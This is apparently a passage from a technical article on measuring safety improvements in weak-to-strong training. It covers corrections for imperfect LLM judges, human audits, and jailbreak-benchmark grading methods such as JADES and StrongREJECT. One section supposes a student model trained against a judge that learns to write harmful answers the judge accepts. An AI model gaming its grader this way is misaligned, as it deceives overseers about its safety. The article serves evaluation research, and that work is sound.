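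The developer also has to decide how to combine the figures. Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean of results on several safety benchmarks, which falls to zero if performance on any benchmark doesn't improve. For two figures of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. This rule would give the invented student a 0, which correctly indicates a problem but hides the improvement in avoiding harm.

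### Raw gains with intervals

The raw gain is the student's score minus the supervisor's. In the invented example, the gain in avoiding harm is 15 points. If each model answered 200 separate prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. The raw gain can be calculated without a ceiling model, and it doesn't become extremely large just because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small.

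A reduction in percentage points doesn't show how much room a model had to improve. In Afrasyab's study, the careful prompt reduced unsafe answers by 30.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and only 6.3 for Grok 4.3. But Gemini started at 80.7% and Grok at 12.0%, so the prompt eliminated just over a third of Gemini's unsafe answers and about half of Grok's.

Raw gains also depend on the grader even when its error rates are the same for all models. With *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, a true gain of 15 points appears as 10.5. The interval around a raw gain usually reflects only chance variation in the prompts or training runs, so even a narrow interval can exclude the true gain. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points, although its true lead was 4.8.

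In some cases, theory gives a minimum gain without any trusted labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

student's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. One could measure the misfit with unlabeled data, since it compares the two models only with each other.

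The proof assumes that each input has one true numerical value and that the student can represent the true function. It also assumes that the student finds the closest fit to the weak labels within a convex set of functions, which is a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A score for how harmful a fixed answer is might roughly meet these conditions. Written refusals don't, because a student can depart from its supervisor by replacing one acceptable overview with another, which doesn't improve the response, or with instructions, which makes it worse.

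### Comparing the whole mix of answers

A developer could instead compare how often each model gives each type of response. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' percentages for each type. This equals the smallest percentage of one model's answers that would have to change type for its percentages to match the other's.

By this measure, the hypothetical weak supervisor is 40 points from the ceiling model trained on overviews, and the student is 55 points away. The student therefore behaves less like that ceiling model than its supervisor does, even though PGR for avoiding harm is 0.5. The student is only 15 points from the ceiling model trained on refusals, while the supervisor is still 40 points away. The full comparison shows the shift toward refusal, but not which mix of responses is better.

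It also treats all changes of type as equally serious. Replacing ten overviews with refusals changes the mix by the same amount as replacing them with full instructions for stealing a car. A developer could assign a larger penalty to the second change, but choosing that penalty requires the same kind of judgment as weighing separate figures.

Finally, two models can have identical mixes of responses and behave very differently. Suppose half the users in a test are car owners and half have announced a plan to steal a car. One model gives overviews to the owners and refuses the others, while another does the reverse. Both refuse half the time and give an overview half the time, so the distance between their mixes is zero. To find the difference, the developer has to compare the responses separately for each kind of request.

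## What can replace a trusted grader?

All of these measures need correct labels for the answers, but people can't read every answer that three models write. They can read a few hundred carefully, and comparing their verdicts with a model judge's can show how often the judge is wrong.

### Correcting a judge with a small audit

Suppose that people read 200 randomly chosen answers from the student whose bad answers were mostly hedged, and that a judge labels the same 200. The people find 150 acceptable. The judge accepts 135 of those and 30 of the other 50, so *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.6. Rearranging the earlier equation for the share of answers a judge accepts gives

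p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge accepted 0.825 of the student's answers, so the formula gives (0.825 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.75, which is the true share.

However, the estimate is very imprecise. The audit measures *f* on only 50 answers, and dividing by 0.3 more than triples any error in the numerator. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.91, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of further answers. The student could be slightly worse than its supervisor (0.60) or slightly better than the ceiling model (0.90). Using only the 200 human labels would give a narrower interval, from 0.69 to 0.81.

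A more accurate judge can reverse this result. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few trusted labels with many model labels, but without dividing by *t* − *f*. It calculates how much higher the judge's average is than the human average on the audited answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on all answers. In the example, the judge accepts 165 of the 200 audited answers and people accept 150, so the judge's rate is 0.075 too high. Subtracting 0.075 from the judge's rate on all answers, 0.825, gives 0.75 again.

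A tuned version lets the developer decide how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on audit + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on audit)

When λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge, and setting λ to 1 gives the plain version. The best value in this example is about 0.39.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the plain version has lower variance than the correction with *t* and *f* when samples are large. The table applies their formulas to the student, with 200 audited answers and unlimited judge labels. The last column shows the results if the judge accepted only 20% of the student's bad answers.

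| Method | 95% interval, f = 0.6 | 95% interval, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.060 | ± 0.060 |
| Correction with t and f | ± 0.165 | ± 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | ± 0.065 | ± 0.049 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ± 0.056 | ± 0.044 |

With the poor judge, the tuned method makes 200 human labels worth about 226. With the better one, they are worth about 371.

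*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller. A weak supervisor that grades a stronger student may well face the same limit.

Very small audits can make the method worse than human labels alone, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Fifteen may be enough for the method to work, but it is far too few to compare two students. With 15 human labels alone, the interval around 0.75 would be about ± 0.22.

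Measuring PGR requires a human audit of all three models. If people read 200 separate answers from each, and the true shares are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the PGR is 0.5 and its estimate has an interval of about ± 0.24. Narrowing that to ± 0.1 would take about 1,150 human labels per model. A developer could use a good judge to reduce the number of human labels, but would still need the audit.

### Why each model needs its own audit

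Auditing the judge once and reusing its error rates would take less work. In the example, the judge's *f* is 0.2 for the supervisor and the ceiling model. Using 0.2 for the student as well gives (0.825 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.89, which is further from the true score than the uncorrected score is. PGR stays at 0.98 because a shared correction cancels out of the ratio.

Separate audits don't always make the comparison reliable either. In Fiedler's biology test, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, correcting each model's score with its own *t* and *f* gave an interval from about −64 to 53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value.

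Fiedler recommends reporting *t* − *f* for each model, and how much it differs between models, before trusting any correction. A large difference is a good reason not to share an audit, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, Gemma and Qwen were practically tied, and the differences in *t* − *f* were small enough to be due to chance. Sharing an audit still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 points with one judge and 8.9 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie.

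An audit can also go out of date during training. Suppose further training lowers the student's acceptable share from 0.75 to 0.5 while *t* and *f* stay the same, and the judge accepts 0.75 of the new answers. The correction with the old *t* and *f* gives the true share, 0.5, but prediction-powered inference with the old audit gives 0.675. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the correction for this reason.

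That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and training against a judge is likely to change them. If the student also learns to write bad answers that the judge accepts 80% of the time, the judge's acceptance rate rises to 0.85. The estimate is then 0.83 using the old *t* and *f*, and 0.775 using the old prediction-powered correction. Both estimates rise even though the student has become much worse. Only a new audit of the current student would reveal the decline.

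*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes limits on how bad the judge can be, which can make an estimate from few human labels more precise. But if a student is trained against the judge, a limit based on earlier answers might no longer hold.

### When the judge finds nothing

No correction can recover information that the judge's labels don't contain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked conversations with AI agents handling transactions and reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. The same would happen to a developer's estimate of the compliance rate if a safety judge never labeled an answer as compliant.

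Some developers only need to know whether a model's rate of harmful answers is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate such a limit into a limit on how many answers the judge may flag:

judge's limit = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit on harmful answers

If the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 10% of acceptable ones, a 10% limit on harmful answers corresponds to a limit of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 17% on flagged answers. The judge's two rates are estimated from a small human audit, so the test lowers the 17% threshold to allow for their uncertainty. This keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model near a chosen level, such as 5%.

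Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments and on answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. It approved safe models more often than human labels alone did when the judge was reliable, but not when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better, but they prefer their own method, partly because it shows what kind of error the judge makes.

A judge must be more accurate to be useful when harm is rare. By the paper's formula, if 5% of a model's answers are actually harmful and the limit is 10%, the judge in this example is worse than no judge. One that flagged 90% of harmful answers and only 1% of acceptable ones would help.

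### Breaking the verdict into parts

Better judging would reduce the correction needed. One approach replaces the question "is this answer safe?" with narrower ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by an industry consortium, does this to measure how well models withstand attempts to get around their safety training. It tests eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten using known attacks.

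The benchmark's automated judge first checks for a refusal, but treats it as an intermediate signal. Unless the answer is a clear refusal, the judge then gives it two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it makes the behavior easier to carry out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. These are the likely scores for some answers to the question about car thieves:

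| Answer | Legitimization | Enablement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0 | 0 | Acceptable |
| Safe partial answer | 1 | 1 | Acceptable |
| Disclaimed compliance | 0 | 2 | Violation |
| Full compliance | 2 | 2 | Violation |
| Praise for car thieves, with no information | 2 | 0 | Violation |

A warning can lower the first score but not the second, so a response that complies but adds a warning is still a violation. A hard refusal and a safe partial answer can also be told apart by their two scores, although they get the same final verdict.

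Nine reviewers labeled the same 40 answers and agreed more on the verdict (reliability 0.88) than on the scores for legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). This is possible because different scores can lead to the same verdict. But the line between enablement scores of 1 and 2 also separates safe partial answers from harmful ones, so disagreement there matters a great deal for refusal training.

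A single reviewer labeled the rest of the 859 answers used to check the judge. The judge passed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable answers. MLCommons also used these labels to choose the judge, so its true error rates may be somewhat higher.

Those error rates can't describe the judge's performance in the benchmark itself. A judge that flags 37.9% of acceptable answers and even more of the violations would flag at least 37.9% of any set. Yet it flagged only 11.08% of answers to the plain requests and 18.65% of answers to the rewritten ones. Correcting the second figure with the audited rates gives

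(18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) ≈ −42%

A negative rate of violations is impossible, so the audited answers must differ from the benchmark's answers in ways that affect the judge. The audited answers came from 15 requests and 12 models, and their labels seemed to depend more on which model wrote the answer than on which person labeled it. MLCommons grades models relative to a reference model, which removes errors common to all of them, but acknowledges that some errors may vary between models. It also excluded one content framing and deception attack because the judge could not handle it properly.

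Mu offers better evidence that the judging procedure matters. Five of the six methods it compares used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so differences among those five come mainly from how they used it. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions, came first. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second. HarmBench's specially trained classifier came third, although it gives only a single verdict.

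The next table shows F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the successful attacks and raises few false alarms.

| Method | F1, set that includes refusals | F1, set without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| JailbreakBench, single verdict | 81.2% | 69.6% |

All three methods did worse without plain refusals, and the single-verdict method declined the most. Accuracy does not show this decline for JADES and StrongREJECT, because most answers in the second set were unsuccessful.

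An invented example shows why splitting a request into questions might help. JADES could divide a request for car-theft instructions into questions about which cars are vulnerable, what tool a thief needs and how to use it, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If a response that apologizes but then complies scores 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on these questions, its total is 0.825, above the 0.25 that JADES requires for a success. The apology doesn't affect the total because it answers none of the questions. A general overview that scores 0.25, 0.25 and 0 gets a total of 0.125 and counts as unsuccessful.

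Splitting the grade into separate criteria is not enough, because the criteria also have to measure what makes an answer harmful. JailbreakRadar also uses three criteria, but it agreed with people much less well. An answer meets one of these criteria if it provides any of the requested information or merely expresses willingness to help, so a harmless answer can meet it. The model that chooses the criteria must also be able to identify what a thief, for example, would need. A weak supervisor with no knowledge of electronic car keys won't include a criterion for whether the answer explains how to copy one.

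Mu's results also leave the boundary of safe partial help largely untested. In the first set, human labelers marked some answers as partial successes, but the main comparison counted these as successes. The second set had only two labels.

### Cheap checks

Counting how often a judge uses each label takes almost no effort, and it identified the small judges in Bin Safi's study that almost never chose "comply". But it can't detect errors that cancel out. If a judge labels 20 cases of disclaimed compliance as safe partial answers and 20 safe partial answers as compliance, these errors leave both counts unchanged.

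Label counts can look plausible even when many of the individual labels are wrong. In Bin Safi's Qwen set, human annotators agreed with only 48.7% of the reference judge's "evasive" labels, and in the Gemma set with 42.5%, although the annotators used somewhat different guidelines. The "evasive" class includes safe partial answers.

A panel of judges can show people which answers to read first. Suppose a panel unanimously accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and disagrees about the other 100. People read those 100 and find 40 harmful. If nobody reads the 900, the developer might conclude that 4% of all the answers are harmful. In the audit from *Escaping Alignment*, about 3% of the answers that two judges had both passed were harmful. At that rate, the 900 would contain another 27 harmful answers.

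The developer could have people read a random 100 of the 900 answers. If they found three harmful ones, the 95% interval for the number of harmful answers among all 900 would be about 6 to 77. A panel saves work on disputed answers, but people can find a mistake that all its members make only by reading answers on which the members agree.

### When the auditors can't tell either

All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Feng and colleagues name safety as a subject where this may not hold, because human disagreement makes the labels unreliable.

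Technical answers raise a harder problem because auditors can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a student's overview of car theft contains several warnings and one detail about an electronic lock. A locksmith might know that the detail is enough to open the car, but nine careful readers without that knowledge might all call the overview safe.

Correcting the judge against these readers would reproduce their mistake. If they accept every good answer from the student and 40% of the bad ones, they will accept 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.85 of its answers. A larger audit would only narrow the interval around 0.85. Suppose they also miss 40% of the ceiling model's bad answers but catch all of the weak supervisor's, which are less sophisticated. The weak supervisor, student and ceiling model then score 0.60, 0.85 and 0.94, and PGR is 0.74 instead of 0.5 because the student gets credit for harmful answers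 that people can't recognize.

In an experiment, researchers can avoid this by choosing subjects that specialists understand. For example, a locksmith could grade the student's answers while a weak model or an untrained person supervises its training. Burns and colleagues similarly used questions with known answers. This would test whether a training method works on that subject, but a developer would still have to assume that it works equally well where no specialist can check.

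Auditors could also be allowed to answer "cannot tell". Suppose they find 140 of the student's 200 answers acceptable and 30 unacceptable, and can't decide about the other 30. The acceptable share in the sample is then between 0.70 and 0.85. If the supervisor's share is 0.60 and the ceiling model's is 0.90, PGR is between 0.33 and 0.83. The width of that range shows how much PGR depends on the undecided answers.

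It is also valid only if the auditors recognize when they can't judge an answer. An auditor who doesn't realize that the detail about the lock matters will mark the answer as acceptable instead of choosing "cannot tell".
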